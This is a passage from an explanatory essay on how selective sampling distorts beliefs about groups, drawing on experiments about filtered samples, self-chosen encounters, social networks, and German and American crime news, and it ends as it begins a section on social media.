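In another experiment, a robot collected rocks on an imaginary planet. Some participants were told that its claw could pick up only small rocks, and others that its camera could detect only rocks containing plaxium. After seeing two small rocks, both groups made similar predictions about whether large rocks contained plaxium. After six, the camera group was more doubtful, and after twelve the gap had widened. Participants evidently understood that the camera could easily find two small rocks in a row by chance, but would be unlikely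 to find twelve if large rocks contained plaxium too.

People had more trouble allowing for how rare large rocks might be on the planet. If large rocks are rare, their absence from the camera's sample means less, so people should draw more similar conclusions from the camera's and the claw's samples. An experiment with 789 people found no clear evidence of this, and neither did three similar ones, though Hayes and colleagues conclude from their research as a whole that people do take such base rates into account.

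People can even reinterpret a sample they have already seen. Hayes, Pham and colleagues (2024), in *Changing your mind about the data*, told 281 people how a robot had selected the small birds, either before or after showing them the birds. Across all the animals, estimates of how likely each was to have plaxium blood averaged 5.1 out of 10 when the robot could collect only small birds and 4.4 when it could collect only animals with plaxium. The timing of the explanation made little difference. In two further experiments, the researchers first gave one explanation, then said there had been a mix-up and the other robot had collected the sample. Participants based their answers on the corrected explanation.

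An earlier study by Ransom and others found that explanations given afterwards had much less effect. That study used rocks from an imaginary planet, and Hayes and colleagues suspect that people find it easier to reconsider a sample of familiar animals.

People also consider why someone chose particular examples. They normally expect a feature to be more widespread if the examples are varied than if they are alike. Hayes, Navarro and colleagues (2019), in *The diversity effect in inductive reasoning depends on sampling assumptions*, found that this expectation depends on believing that a helpful person picked the examples. A helpful person who knew that the feature was widespread would choose varied examples, so similar ones suggest that it is less widespread. If the examples came up at random, they may be similar by chance.

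These results are encouraging, but they mostly concern how far a feature extends beyond the group in the sample. Someone reading a page of complaints about a delivery firm has to judge instead how common lateness is within that firm. In the rock experiment and the 2024 bird study, the explanation affected judgements about things unlike the sample more than judgements about things like it. People may understand that filtering makes the absence of other groups informative without realising how little the sample tells them about how common the feature is in the group they have seen.

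### Fiedler's account

Klaus Fiedler, who attributed illusory correlation to the smaller sample people see of a minority, argues more broadly that people are fairly accurate about what a sample contains but naive about how it reached them. Enke explains that psychologists call this view of the mind the "naive intuitive statistician". Such a person assumes that the average or rate in a sample is the same in the population. For example, a reader of the news page about couriers might correctly remember what share of those featured were thieves, and err only in assuming that the same share applies to the whole firm.

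Enke's control group fits the first half of this account, since its members answered almost perfectly when every number was on the screen. The experiments with birds and rocks are evidence against a strong version of the second half. Hayes and colleagues say their participants showed no "myopia" about how sampling affects what they can infer. Fiedler uses "myopia" to mean the failure to look beyond the sample.

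Differences between the experiments explain much of the disagreement. Before judging the rocks, participants saw a picture of the claw or the camera, read what it could collect, and had to pass a quiz about it. The filter was simple and fresh in their minds. Enke's participants had also passed a quiz, but they then had to average several numbers, and many forgot about the missing ones until a hint reminded them. In the investment game, participants had to work out what other investors had seen and how they had used it, and most fell short.

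The form of the answer probably also matters. A participant who lowers an estimate for lizards from six to five has allowed for the filter, but nobody can say whether one point was enough. In Enke's experiment, someone who made a similar adjustment in the right direction could still score well above zero for neglect. Participants in the urn experiment chose between only three rates, so even a rough correction could lead them to the right one.

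If Fiedler is right, reasoning better about a sample won't help someone who never questions where it came from. López-Pérez and colleagues tested how carefully their participants reflected before answering. When the filter was unexplained, the most reflective participants treated the visible balls as a random sample more consistently than the others, and so were more likely to overestimate the share of red balls.

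## Samples people select for themselves

In most of those experiments, a computer or a robot decided which cases participants saw. In everyday life, people often select the cases themselves when they choose which firms to use, whom to talk to and whom to hire, and their choices can bias a sample as badly as an editor's can.

### Avoiding a group after a bad start

People usually see more of those they like. Denrell (2005), in *Why Most People Disapprove of Me*, argues that this makes bad first impressions last longer than good ones. Someone who mistakenly likes a new acquaintance will meet them again and probably discover the mistake, but someone who mistakenly dislikes them will stay away and never find out. *The Hot Stove Effect* (2023) makes the same point about restaurants, since people go back to the ones they liked and avoid those where they had a bad meal. The name comes from Mark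 Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove lid won't sit on a cold one either.

Suppose half of a delivery firm's couriers are punctual, and a hundred new customers with flat priors each order one parcel. By the rule of succession, the fifty who get a late courier estimate a 1/3 chance that the next one will be punctual. They switch to another firm, so their estimate stays at 1/3. The fifty who get a punctual courier estimate 2/3 and order nine more parcels. On average 4.5 of those arrive on time, so their average estimate falls to (5.5 + 1)/(10 + 2), or 54%.

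| First courier | Customers | Estimate after one parcel | Further parcels | Average final estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late | 50 | 33% | 0 | 33% |
| Punctual | 50 | 67% | 9 | 54% |

The average final estimate is 44%, although the true rate is 50%. If every customer had ordered ten parcels, the average estimate would have been 50%. Each courier was a random draw from the firm, but half the customers stopped ordering because their first delivery was bad.

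This can happen even when people don't avoid a group completely. Denrell (2024), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, imagines a learner who takes two draws from a source whose true average is zero. The learner then takes ten more draws if the first two average above zero, but only one more if they average below it. A first average of +1 will typically shrink to 1/6, because the ten new draws dilute it, while a first average of −1 will shrink only to −2/3. If the draws have a standard deviation of 1, the expected final average is −0.14, and about 59% of learners end up below zero. The bias fades as samples grow. It reverses for anyone who collects more evidence after a bad start, such as a manager who watches a new employee closely after an early mistake.

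The customers who gave up on the firm did not reason badly, since 1/3 is the right estimate after one late courier. Denrell proves that when Bayesian learners sample in this way, their errors average to zero across everything they might be learning about, but in standard cases most of them still end up with estimates on the low side. Suppose the customers try many firms, whose rates of punctuality are spread evenly from 0 to 100%. Their average estimate will be the correct 50%, but 59% of them will end up with an estimate below 50% and only 36% with one above it, although half the firms are better than that. The average is still correct because the many customers who gave up have moderately low estimates, while the fewer who stayed with a good firm have very high ones.

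We keep meeting our neighbours and colleagues whether we like them or not, so they have a chance to correct a bad impression. We can more easily avoid people from a group we rarely deal with, so a bad impression of them is more likely to last. Denrell's 2005 paper offers this as one reason why people think worse of members of other groups.

### Settling on a group after a good start

People can also come to underrate a group that has never let them down. In *Globally Inaccurate Stereotypes*, Bai, Fiske and Griffiths (2022) imagine someone who needs help from strangers from four groups. Members of every group help 90% of the time, but the person doesn't know this. To get as much help as possible over 40 rounds, the person has to balance trying new groups against returning to one that has already helped.

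*Thompson sampling* is a standard way of striking this balance. The learner starts with the flat prior, Beta(1, 1), for each group's rate of helping, and then repeats three steps:

1. Draw one number at random from the current distribution for each group.
2. Ask a member of the group with the highest number for help.
3. Add 1 to the first number in that group's Beta distribution if the member helps, or to the second if not.

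This method chooses each group with the probability that the learner currently assigns to that group being the most helpful. In the first round, every group has a 25% chance of being chosen. If the chosen group's member refuses to help, the group's distribution becomes Beta(1, 2), and its chance of being chosen next falls to 10%. If the member helps, the distribution becomes Beta(2, 1), and the chance rises to 40%. The table shows what happens when one group's members keep helping and the learner has not yet tried the others.

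| Times helped in a row | Estimate for this group | Estimate for each other group | Chance of choosing this group next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| 1 | 67% | 50% | 40% |
| 2 | 75% | 50% | 50% |
| 5 | 86% | 50% | 67% |
| 10 | 92% | 50% | 79% |

Since nine in ten people help, the learner's first experiences with whichever group they try first will probably be good. The learner then has less and less reason to try the other groups, and for lack of evidence keeps underestimating how helpful they are. The learner loses nothing by this, because no other group would have been more helpful, and so is not disappointed into reconsidering.

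Bai and colleagues ran 50 simulations of 40 rounds each. The simulated learners mostly dealt with one of four groups and rated it above the rest. Learners who instead chose groups at random met all four equally often and made more accurate estimates. The false differences depend partly on the flat prior, under which learners expect an untried group to help only half the time. A learner who started from Beta(9, 1) would expect every group to help 90% of the time and would be less likely to misjudge them. The result is therefore most relevant to people who expect too little of strangers.

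The researchers then tested 2,404 people in two online experiments. Participants visited an imaginary city and spent 40 rounds asking members of four groups, the Tufas, Aimas, Rekus and Wekis, to help with a small business. They earned a cent each time someone helped. In the main comparison, every group helped 90% of the time. Some participants chose whom to ask, while others met people the program picked at random, ten from each group. In the first experiment, those who chose for themselves met their favourite group 22 times on average, and the others ten, seven and five times. Afterwards, everyone estimated how many times out of 100 each group would help.

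| How participants met people | Average estimates, from highest to lowest | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment, own choice | 86, 67, 57, 42 | 44 |
| First experiment, at random | 93, 88, 83, 76 | 17 |
| Second experiment, own choice | 84, 72, 62, 52 | 32 |
| Second experiment, at random | 90, 84, 77, 68 | 22 |
| Second experiment, another participant's choices and results | 89, 75, 65, 54 | 35 |

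A gap appears even when meetings are random, partly because the researchers ranked each participant's groups before averaging, which turns chance differences into a pattern. Choosing freely widened the gap by 27 points in the first experiment but only 10 in the second. The second experiment was much larger, so its estimate is probably better. Participants in the last row made no choices and saw what had happened to someone who did. The gap in their estimates was at least as large, which suggests that the error comes from the lopsided sample rather than from feeling in control.

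Participants were probably also less careful than the simulated learners. In the first experiment, their average estimate for the lowest group was 42%, but someone with a flat prior would estimate 50% for a group they had never met.

Real stereotypes are often more complicated than a ranking from best to worst, as people may see one group as competent but cold and another as warm but incompetent. In *Costly Exploration Produces Stereotypes With Dimensions of Warmth and Competence* (2024), Bai, Griffiths and Fiske asked whether the same process could produce such beliefs. In their main experiment, 1,310 participants either recommended members of the four invented groups for 20 real kinds of job or watched the city's mayor fill the jobs at random. Every group member had a 90% chance of succeeding in any job.

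Participants who made their own choices generalised from one job to similar ones. After finding that Rekus made good custodians, for example, they also recommended Rekus as cashiers and dishwashers. They then judged the groups by the jobs they had given them. One participant mostly put Tufas in jobs with high status but little need for trustworthiness, and came to see them as competent but not warm. A group could thus get a reputation for incompetence by succeeding at low-status work. Participants who watched the mayor saw smaller differences between the groups. The effect on whom participants hired was clearer than the effect on their opinions of the groups, and participants varied a great deal.

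In a further experiment with 807 people, Bai and colleagues tried three ways of getting participants to explore more. They paid a bonus for diverse hires, lowered every group's chance of success so that participants were less likely to be satisfied with an early hire, or made some groups unavailable at random. Each change led participants to spread their hires more widely and, to a lesser extent, to see the groups as more alike. This is good evidence that reluctance to try something new produced the differences.

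### Judging by the people one knows

Even someone who never avoids or favours a group meets a selected sample, because nobody's acquaintances are a random draw from the population. People tend to associate with others like themselves, a tendency called *homophily*. Some people also have far more contacts than others, so far more people see what they do.

A small example shows both. Ten people work at a courier depot. The two shift leaders each know all eight drivers but not each other, because they work different shifts. The drivers work in pairs, and each driver knows only their partner and the two shift leaders. Two of the ten people smoke, so the true smoking rate is 20%. Suppose everyone estimates the rate from the people they know.

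If the shift leaders are the smokers, every driver knows three people, two of whom smoke, and so estimates a smoking rate of 67%. The shift leaders know only non-smokers and estimate zero. If the smokers are instead two drivers who work together, each of them knows one smoker among three people and estimates 33%. Each shift leader knows two smokers among eight people and estimates 25%, and the other six drivers know no smokers.

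| Who smokes | Smokers' average estimate | Non-smokers' average estimate | Everyone's average estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two shift leaders | 0% | 67% | 53% |
| Two drivers who work together | 33% | 6% | 12% |

The network and the number of smokers are the same in both cases. When the smokers are the best-connected people, most people at the depot think smokers are a majority. When the smokers mix with each other, they overestimate how common smoking is, and nearly everyone else underestimates it.

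The formula for a selective source applies here too. Eight people know each shift leader and three know each driver, so a shift leader is 8/3 times as likely as a driver to appear in a sample of acquaintances. If the shift leaders are the smokers, the odds of 2:8 become 2:3, and smokers make up 40% of all the acquaintances people at the depot have. The average estimate is even higher, at 53%, because the drivers have few acquaintances and all know both shift leaders.

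Lerman, Yan and Wu (2015), in *The Majority Illusion in Social Networks*, named the effect and studied it in much larger networks. In some simulated networks of 10,000 people, only 5% had a certain feature, but for 60% to 80% of people, most of their contacts could have it. The illusion was strongest when well-connected people had the feature, a few people had most of the connections, and those people were connected mainly to people with few contacts.

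The researchers also used real networks, including one of links between political blogs, but they chose which members had the feature. Their results therefore show how large the illusion can be, not how often it happens. *Majority Illusions in Large Random Networks* (2026) proves that, for a broad class of networks, if a feature is assigned at random, the chance that most people are under the illusion tends to zero as the network grows. An illusion affecting most people in a large network therefore usually requires the feature to be related to people's positions in the network. Celebrities and heavy posters on social media may provide that connection.

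Lee, Karimi and colleagues (2017), in *Homophily and minority size explain perception biases in social networks*, surveyed 300 people in the United States, Germany and South Korea to look for the effects of homophily. They asked participants whether they did things such as smoke or give to charity, how many of their personal contacts did, and how many people in the country did. They compared the last answer with national surveys. Among participants who mixed mainly with people like themselves, those in a minority tended to overestimate the minority's size, while those in the majority tended to underestimate it. These errors were much smaller, and sometimes reversed, among participants with more mixed contacts.

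The survey didn't fit the theory perfectly, because even people in the majority who rarely met members of a very small minority sometimes overestimated its size. Lee and colleagues suggest that this comes from random error, since a guess at a rate of 5% can be too high by far more than five points but too low by at most five. Participants also supplied the figures for both their contacts and the country. Someone who thinks that everybody smokes may give a high answer to both questions, so the link between the answers need not mean that people infer one from the other.

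In the networks that Lee and colleagues simulated, comparing notes with friends improved people's estimates only when they had contacts unlike themselves, since friends who are all alike have mostly seen the same things. *Beyond the Wisdom of the Crowd* (Palermo, Loreto and Cimini, 2026) models what happens if people keep replacing their own estimate with the average of their contacts' estimates. This process gives each person a weight proportional to the number of people they know. At the depot, everyone would eventually agree on 40% if the shift leaders smoked and 15% if the two drivers did, so agreement doesn't show that an estimate is accurate.

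In one simulation, two groups were the same size, but members of one had on average twice as many contacts within their own group as members of the other. The better-connected group appeared to make up 63% of the population. When Palermo and colleagues tested their model on the survey data from the three countries, it predicted people's average estimates somewhat better than the rates among their contacts did. Both predictions were still off by more than sampling error could explain, and the researchers think psychological biases probably account for some of the remaining error.

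### Motives, culture and real differences

Careful learners with no ill will can therefore end up with false beliefs about groups, because they avoid some people, settle on others or know an unusual set of people. This doesn't show that most prejudice starts this way. Bergh and Lindskog (2019) contrast explanations based on unrepresentative samples with those based on motives, and point out that people can favour their own group without having met anyone from either group. Biased samples can't explain that favouritism, which Henri Tajfel and his colleagues found in an experiment published in 1971 after simply dividing people into arbitrary groups.

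Blum's objection that stereotypes formed from private encounters should vary from person to person also counts against this explanation, since luck in the first few rounds decided which group each participant in the imaginary city favoured. Bai and colleagues accept that they have explained only individual beliefs, and suggest that these could become shared as people pass information to one another. *Social coordination perpetuates stereotypic expectations and behaviors across generations* (2024) describes how shared beliefs can last. If people use group membership to predict how others will behave, and those others act as expected in order to coordinate with them, the stereotype can keep fulfilling itself after its original cause has gone.

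Groups may also differ for other reasons. The experiments made all the groups equally helpful so that any difference participants perceived would be false, so they can't show how often beliefs about real groups are false. In another part of the first experiment, Bai and colleagues gave the four groups helping rates of 10%, 30%, 50% and 90%. Participants who chose for themselves generally found the most helpful group, and their estimates were more accurate than when the groups were all alike, but they were still wrong about the groups they had met least.

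## What news coverage selects, and what audiences infer

Brill, Pohle and colleagues (2026) note in *Framing criminals in German regional newspapers* that most people in Western countries have little direct experience of crime. The criminals these people know of are mostly ones they have read about or seen on television.

On 1 August 2016, three boys went into a pharmacy in the German town of Hattingen. Two of them distracted an employee with questions in English and broken German while the third hid in a side room. Another employee found him, the owner locked the door, and the police arrested all three on suspicion of attempted theft. The police press release, reproduced in *The Police as Gatekeepers of Information* (Elshehawy, Frey and colleagues, 2025), gave the boys' ages, 13 and 14, and said they were of Romanian descent.

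Before newspaper readers could learn about those boys, a regional press office had to decide that the arrest was worth publicising, and a press officer had to decide to mention the boys' descent. An editor then had to decide whether to print the story, keep that detail, and follow up later. If these choices depend on a suspect's origin, their effects multiply. Suppose the police are 1.5 times as likely to publicise a crime if the suspect is foreign, editors are 1.5 times as likely to print it, and reporters are four times as likely to state the suspect's origin. A foreign suspect is then nine times as likely as a German one to appear in the newspaper with their origin stated.

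### What the police disclose

Elshehawy and colleagues estimate that German police publicise fewer than 2% of recorded crimes. Many local newspapers republish the press releases word for word, so crimes the police don't publicise often stay out of the news. Official guidelines let press officers mention a suspect's nationality if there is a "justified public interest", but don't clearly define the term. One officer told the researchers that around 2019, when asylum was a heated political issue, his unit deliberately publicised incidents involving asylum seekers so that nobody on the right could accuse it of hiding them.

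To find out if this was a wider pattern, the researchers collected 972,231 press releases from 324 police stations, published between January 2014 and August 2024. They used a language model, GPT-4o, to mark every release with any sign that a suspect was foreign, and found it about as reliable as people at this task. They then compared releases from just before and just after dates when immigration was unusually prominent. The share of crimes that foreigners commit is unlikely to jump within a few days or weeks, so a sudden change in the releases probably reflects a change in what the police choose to disclose.

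On New Year's Eve 2015, groups of men robbed and sexually assaulted hundreds of women in Cologne. Witnesses described many of the men as North African or Middle Eastern, but the first police reports didn't mention this, and critics accused the police of a cover-up. In the following 30 days, press releases across Germany were about 5 percentage points more likely to mention a suspect's foreign origin than in the 30 days before. The increase was still about 4 points outside North Rhine-Westphalia, the state that includes Cologne, so reports about the attacks themselves can't explain it. Mentions of German suspects did not increase. The change lasted roughly a year.

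State governments control most of Germany's police, so the researchers also studied state elections. Mentions of foreign origin were about 3 percentage points more common in the two days before an election than in the two days after, a difference equal to 32% of the average rate. The difference was larger when more voters named immigration as one of the country's main problems. Releases from the federal police, which the states don't control, showed no clear change.

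The election result is less secure than the one for Cologne. It rests on only 2,219 releases, and because the elections fall on Sundays, it compares Fridays and Saturdays with Mondays and Tuesdays. To check whether the day of the week explained the result, the researchers repeated the comparison around 1,000 randomly chosen Sundays and put the probability of a result that strong at 0.3%. But when Elshehawy, Frey and colleagues (2025) presented an earlier version, *The Politics of Crime Reporting*, the same kind of test gave 8.6%.

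Neither comparison shows how far press releases depart from the true share of foreign suspects, because in most years more than 85% of the releases gave no nationality. Foreigners are a large majority of the suspects whose nationality the police stated, but they would be a small minority of all suspects in the releases if the rest were German. Elshehawy and colleagues therefore decline to compare their releases with the crime statistics. The best-known study of German news coverage does compare coverage with those statistics.

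### Whose origin the media mention

To protect minorities from prejudice, Germany's advisory press code asks journalists not to mention that a suspect belongs to a minority unless the public has a legitimate interest in knowing. Journalists who follow it will sometimes decide that a suspect's Syrian nationality is relevant, but will rarely see a reason to state that a suspect is German. The code therefore makes a foreign suspect's origin more likely to be reported than a German's.

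Since 2007, the journalism professor Thomas Hestermann has tracked how German media cover foreign crime suspects. Between January and April 2025, his team examined 168 television reports on violent crime in Germany, involving 146 suspects, and 330 newspaper articles, involving 263. DW's *German media bias falsely inflates crime by foreigners* (2025) quotes his conclusion that the media mention foreign suspects about three times more often than their share in police statistics. According to Logan's *German media disproportionately cover crimes where suspect is “foreign”*, a quarter of the television reports stated the suspect's origin, and in 94.6% of those the suspect was foreign or had a recent family history of migration. A third of the newspaper articles stated the origin, and the corresponding share was 90.8%. In the police statistics, foreigners made up 34.3% of suspects in violent crimes.

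In *When “Overrepresentation” Is a Statistical Illusion*, Loecher objects that Hestermann counts only the reports that name a suspect's origin. Journalists are more likely to name it when it seems relevant, as it might after a terrorist attack. Loecher also objects to using police statistics as the benchmark, because they include ordinary crimes such as bar fights, while national media choose crimes that are rare, brutal and frightening. If foreigners commit a larger share of the shocking crimes than of the ordinary ones, they will make up a larger share of suspects in the news than in police statistics, even if journalists treat all suspects alike.

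Loecher is right that the reports without a named origin matter. Hestermann's percentages leave a very wide range for the true share of foreigners among the suspects that the media covered:

| | Television | Newspapers |
|---|---|---|
| Reports that name a foreign origin | 24% | 30% |
| Reports that name a German origin | 1% | 3% |
| Reports that name no origin | 75% | 67% |
| Foreign share if all unnamed suspects were German | 24% | 30% |
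| Foreign share if all unnamed suspects were foreign | 99% | 97% |

The police figure of 34% falls within both ranges, so journalists may have chosen stories in exact proportion to the crime statistics. If they did, television reports must have named the origin of about 69% of the foreign suspects they covered and only 2% of the Germans, and newspapers 88% and 5%. Whether the imbalance came from choosing stories or from naming origins, a foreign suspect was about 34 times as likely as a German one to appear on television with their origin named.

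This comes from the same numbers as "three times". Hestermann's figure is one percentage divided by another (94.6 by 34.3). With this benchmark it could never exceed 2.9, because the first percentage cannot be above 100. Comparing odds, as in the formula for the news page about couriers, avoids this ceiling. An earlier report by Hestermann (2022) gave a ratio of odds, 16, so the lower figure since then does not show that coverage has become fairer.

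The objection about grave crimes is weaker, though it has some force. Hestermann's benchmark was already violent crime, not all crime. In *The Usual Suspects*, Keita, Renault and Valette (2022) found that foreigners' share of the suspects was similar for most types of violent crime in German police statistics, so a preference for covering murders over assaults wouldn't much change the share of foreigners among reported suspects. But their categories are broad, and a preference for covering attacks on strangers in public places might change that share.

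Journalists also name origins unevenly when they report less serious crimes. Brill and colleagues studied 486 reports from four German regional newspapers in the first seven months of 2024, most often about theft or assault. The reports named a non-German background in 13% of cases and a German one in 3%. The figures were 24% and 1% in reports about thieves and burglars, but 3% and 5% in reports about vandals. *Unter Druck*, an article based on Hestermann's long-term data, reports that the imbalance is especially strong for knife attacks. Since those are all the same kind of crime, differences between kinds of crime can't fully explain the imbalance.

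Editors also decide how often to return to a story. In early 2025, an Afghan man drove a car into a crowd in Munich, killing two people, and soon afterwards a German man did the same in Mannheim. Hestermann's team counted twice as many mentions of the Munich attack as of the Mannheim one. He treats this as an example of bias, but Loecher replies that the Munich driver was an Islamist extremist and the Mannheim driver was reportedly mentally ill. An ideological attack may be a sign of more to come, which is a reason to keep reporting on it. Loecher is right that a single pair of cases can't separate nationality from motive. But whatever the reason for the repeated coverage, people who remember the reports and not the events may count one attack several times.

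The evidence shows that German media name the origin of foreign suspects far more often than that of Germans, but not that they choose more stories about foreigners than a nationality-blind editor would. Even if Loecher's defence of journalists is right, people can't reliably infer the foreign share of suspects from the news. Suppose there are 10,000 suspects in violent crimes, 34% of them foreign. Twenty of the crimes are shocking attacks on strangers, and foreigners commit sixteen of those. An editor who never considers nationality covers all twenty, plus twenty of the remaining crimes picked at random, of which about seven have foreign suspects. Foreigners then make up 23 of the 40 suspects in the news, or 57%, so an audience that takes the coverage as typical will greatly overestimate the foreign share.

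The same selection can also make a group look better than it is. In Hestermann's 2022 report, about a third of the items that touched on migration were about sport, mostly outstanding athletes of foreign origin. Migrants in crime stories appeared as suspects five times as often as they appeared as victims. Someone who learned about migrants only from this coverage would overestimate how many are criminals and how many are star athletes.

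### Which groups American television overrepresents

Travis Dixon and Charlotte Williams compared crime news on American national television with official figures. Their sample was 146 episodes of news programmes from 2008 to 2012, of which 90 contained crime stories. The University of Illinois' *Muslims and Latinos much more prominent in TV crime news* summarises the results:

| | Share on television | Share in the comparison figures |
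|---|---|---|
| Muslims among domestic terrorism suspects | 81% | 6% |
| Latinos among immigrants accused of crimes | 97% | 47% |
| Black people among violent offenders | 19% | 39% |
| Black people among homicide victims | 22% | 48% |

The comparison for Latinos is rough because the 47% is their share of all immigrants, not of immigrants accused of crimes. The figures for black Americans are more directly comparable, and they surprised the researchers because earlier studies, including some by Dixon, had found that television *over*represented black people as criminals. Dixon suggests that journalists paid more attention to threats that seemed to come from outside the country after the September 2001 attacks, and with crime falling since the 1990s.

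If he is right, editors don't have a fixed bias against one group, and a correction that worked for the news of the 1990s would make today's estimates worse. Different sources can also be biased in different directions. Elshehawy and colleagues cite Grunwald, Nyarko and Rappaport's finding that American police forces post on social media about minority suspects more often than local arrest rates justify. An American who follows both the local police and the national news could therefore get conflicting impressions of the same group.

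### How coverage changes opinions

It is hard to tell whether coverage changes what people think, because newspapers often write what their readers already believe. Researchers have to find cases in which coverage changed for reasons unrelated to readers' beliefs.

In November 2009, Swiss voters approved a ban on building minarets, with 57.6% in favour. For *Anti-Muslim Voting and Media Coverage of Immigrant Crimes*, Couttenier, Hatte and colleagues (2021) combined detailed crime records with coverage in 12 newspapers and the results from 1,980 municipalities. They found that newspapers had greatly over-reported crimes by immigrants in the months before the vote. Because the timing and location of crimes are partly a matter of chance, some newspapers had more immigrant crimes to report before the vote than others, and the researchers used this variation to study the coverage's effect. Support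 for the ban was higher where people read more of this coverage. The researchers estimate that without the media's bias, 53.5% would have voted in favour, so the ban would still have passed, but by about half the margin.

The referendum was about a Muslim building, but the crime reports were about immigrants of all kinds, so some voters must have extended what they had read to a group that only partly overlapped with the people in the news. The reports may have made these voters angrier at immigrants without changing their estimate of how many are criminals.

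Coverage of crime doesn't always affect opinions of immigrants. Mastrorocco and Minale (2018), cited by Keita and colleagues, found that watching Italian television channels that gave disproportionate time to crime strongly affected how people perceived crime, but had no significant effect on how much they worried about immigration. Viewers can evidently overestimate how dangerous their country is without blaming a particular group.

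The most informative case is a rule change at the *Sächsische Zeitung*, a regional daily in Dresden. After the Cologne attacks, many Germans accused the press of concealing where criminals came from. In July 2016 the paper announced that it would always give the origin of offenders and suspects, whether they were German or foreign. Its editors argued that leaving nationality out encouraged rumours, which harmed the people the press code was meant to protect.

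Keita and colleagues searched 402,819 crime-related articles from 25 newspapers for words that indicate a nationality or origin. After the announcement, the share of crime articles that mentioned an origin rose by about 8 percentage points more at the *Sächsische Zeitung* than at the other newspapers. Most of the increase came from mentions of German origin. The newspaper didn't change how many crime stories it published, which kinds of crime it reported or its tone.

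The researchers then used 110,364 answers about immigration, collected from 2014 to 2018, from a long-running survey in which Germans say how worried they are about various issues. The *Sächsische Zeitung* had as much as 70% of newspaper sales in some districts around Dresden and almost none outside the region, so the researchers could check whether worry changed more where more people read it. Their estimates imply that in a district where it had 70% of sales, the new rule reduced the share of people who were "very concerned" about immigration by 3 to 6 percentage points. The national average was 34%. Concern about crime rose by about 5 points in such a district, while concern about health, the environment and the economy did not clearly change. Readers had apparently begun to see crime less as a consequence of immigration and more as a problem in its own right.

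These results depend on how the researchers compared people. When they didn't allow for different regional trends, they found that worry about immigration had grown more where the newspaper sold well. The fall appeared only when they compared people in the same region at the same time, so much of the evidence comes from a few districts around Dresden. The estimated effect on support for the AfD, Germany's main anti-immigration party, is also surprisingly large. It implies a fall of about 3 points in a district where the newspaper had 70% of sales, although only 1.9% of respondents nationally named the AfD as their preferred party. However, the change in worry began just after the announcement, and Keita and colleagues found no such change for other newspapers sold in Saxony.

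Keita and colleagues offer several explanations for the effect, but the survey can't distinguish between them because it measured people's worries, not their beliefs about crime rates. Readers may have treated the suspects whose origin was reported as a sample, and revised their estimates when more of them turned out to be German. Crime may also have become a less distinctive feature of foreigners, which in the representativeness model would make people exaggerate it less. Or readers may have assumed that suspects whose origin wasn't reported were foreign. If so, leaving out origins under the press code had misled them, because many of those suspects were German. The effect was larger among people with less education and those aged 50 or under, which Keita and colleagues attribute to their knowing less about the true rates beforehand.

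Two German states have since told their police to give nationality in every press release, Mecklenburg-Vorpommern in 2020 and North Rhine-Westphalia in 2024. Elshehawy and colleagues warn that this could backfire. Always giving nationality removes the bias in when it is mentioned, but if the police publicise a disproportionate number of crimes by foreigners, readers will still see an unrepresentative sample, now with a nationality attached to every case.

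### Perceived and actual crime

Germans are increasingly worried about crime, especially in connection with migration, according to the German economic research institute DIW (2025). Yet crime rates have tended to fall since the early 2000s, while the number of immigrants has grown strongly. The worry has some basis, since violent crime had been rising again until recently. It fell by 2.3% in 2025, the first fall since 2021, according to the interior ministry's statement on the latest police statistics (Bundesinnenministerium, *PKS 2025*, 2026).

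"Immigrants cause crime" can mean that immigrants commit more crimes per head than other residents, or that a place becomes more dangerous when immigrants arrive. The first claim is partly true in Germany. Hermann estimates that foreigners are about two to three times as likely as Germans to be suspects, after removing distortions such as tourists, who appear in the police figures but not in the population. Alipour and Adema (2025), in *Steigert Migration die Kriminalität?*, attribute most of the difference to where foreigners live, and less of it to their being younger and more often male. Many foreigners live in cities with high crime rates, where Germans commit more crimes too.

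Alipour and Adema found no support for the second claim. Between 2018 and 2023, crime did not rise more in places where the foreign share of the population grew more. This is compatible with the higher rate among foreigners if that rate mostly reflects the cities they move to.

If about 15% of Germany's residents are foreign, police figures imply that a foreigner is roughly three times as likely as a German to be a suspect in a violent crime. Someone who saw only the suspects whose origin was named on television, and treated them as a random sample of suspects, would conclude that a foreigner was about a hundred times as likely. Probably nobody believes that, so audiences must correct for some of the selection or draw on other information. But they don't correct enough. Elshehawy and colleagues cite surveys from several countries in which people consistently overestimate the share of crimes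 that foreigners commit and the share of prisoners who are immigrants.

Americans who link immigration with crime are further from the facts, because there the difference runs the other way. Barba, in *Why the Second Trump Administration Is Making Americans’ Perception of Migrant Crime*, notes that people born in the United States commit crimes at far higher rates than undocumented immigrants do. In a 2024 survey that Barba reports, 43% of Americans nevertheless thought that immigrants increase crime in local communities. Here is how the figure varied with the news that people trusted most:

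| Most trusted television news | Share who think immigrants increase local crime |
|---|---|
| Far-right sources | 84% |
| Fox News | 76% |
| Does not watch television news | 42% |
| Mainstream television news | 29% |

Fox News may convince some of its viewers that immigrants are dangerous, but people who already think so may choose the channel because its coverage matches their view. The split between the parties was just as wide, at 73% of Republicans and 17% of Democrats. Among people who watch no television news, the figure was almost the same as for the whole country.

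In *Perceptions of Immigrants as a Criminal Threat*, Baranauskas and Stowell (2025) analysed a 2016 national survey and found that Americans who disliked undocumented immigrants, Hispanics or Muslims were much more likely to think that immigrants increase crime, as were white people who preferred their own racial group. A survey taken at one time can't show which came first, since believing that a group is dangerous is also a reason to dislike it. The Swiss and Saxon studies avoid this problem because readers' attitudes didn't determine when crimes happened in Switzerland, and probably didn't lead an editor in Dresden to change the rules. These studies show that coverage has an effect of its own, but not that it accounts for most of the gap between perceived and actual rates.

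Readers' attitudes can also affect what they learn from a news report. In a study described by the Weizenbaum Institute, a German research centre, participants with xenophobic views found news articles especially credible when the suspects were foreign. Participants with hardly any such views found those articles less credible than ones that described the suspects as German or gave no origin. Both groups were filtering news that the police and editors had already filtered, so two people could read the same newspaper and, by discounting different stories, end up with different samples of the country's criminals.

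## Social media: who posts, and what ranking algorithms promote

Police officers and editors decide which members of a group newspaper readers hear about. Anyone can post on social media, but posts pass through two filters before they reach a reader. First, users choose whether to post and how often, and people who post constantly may differ from those who rarely do. Second, the platform chooses which posts to show, usually by *engagement ranking*, which orders them by the predicted chance that the reader will click, reply, like or share. Someone who forms a view of Republicans, cyclists or nurses by scrolling through their posts is generalising only from the posts that passed both filters.

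### Frequent posters

Suppose a platform has 1,000 users, of whom 30 are hostile. Each hostile user writes ten hostile posts a day, and everyone else writes one ordinary post. Hostile users then write 300 of the day's 1,270 posts. If half of the other users never post, hostile users write 300 of 785.

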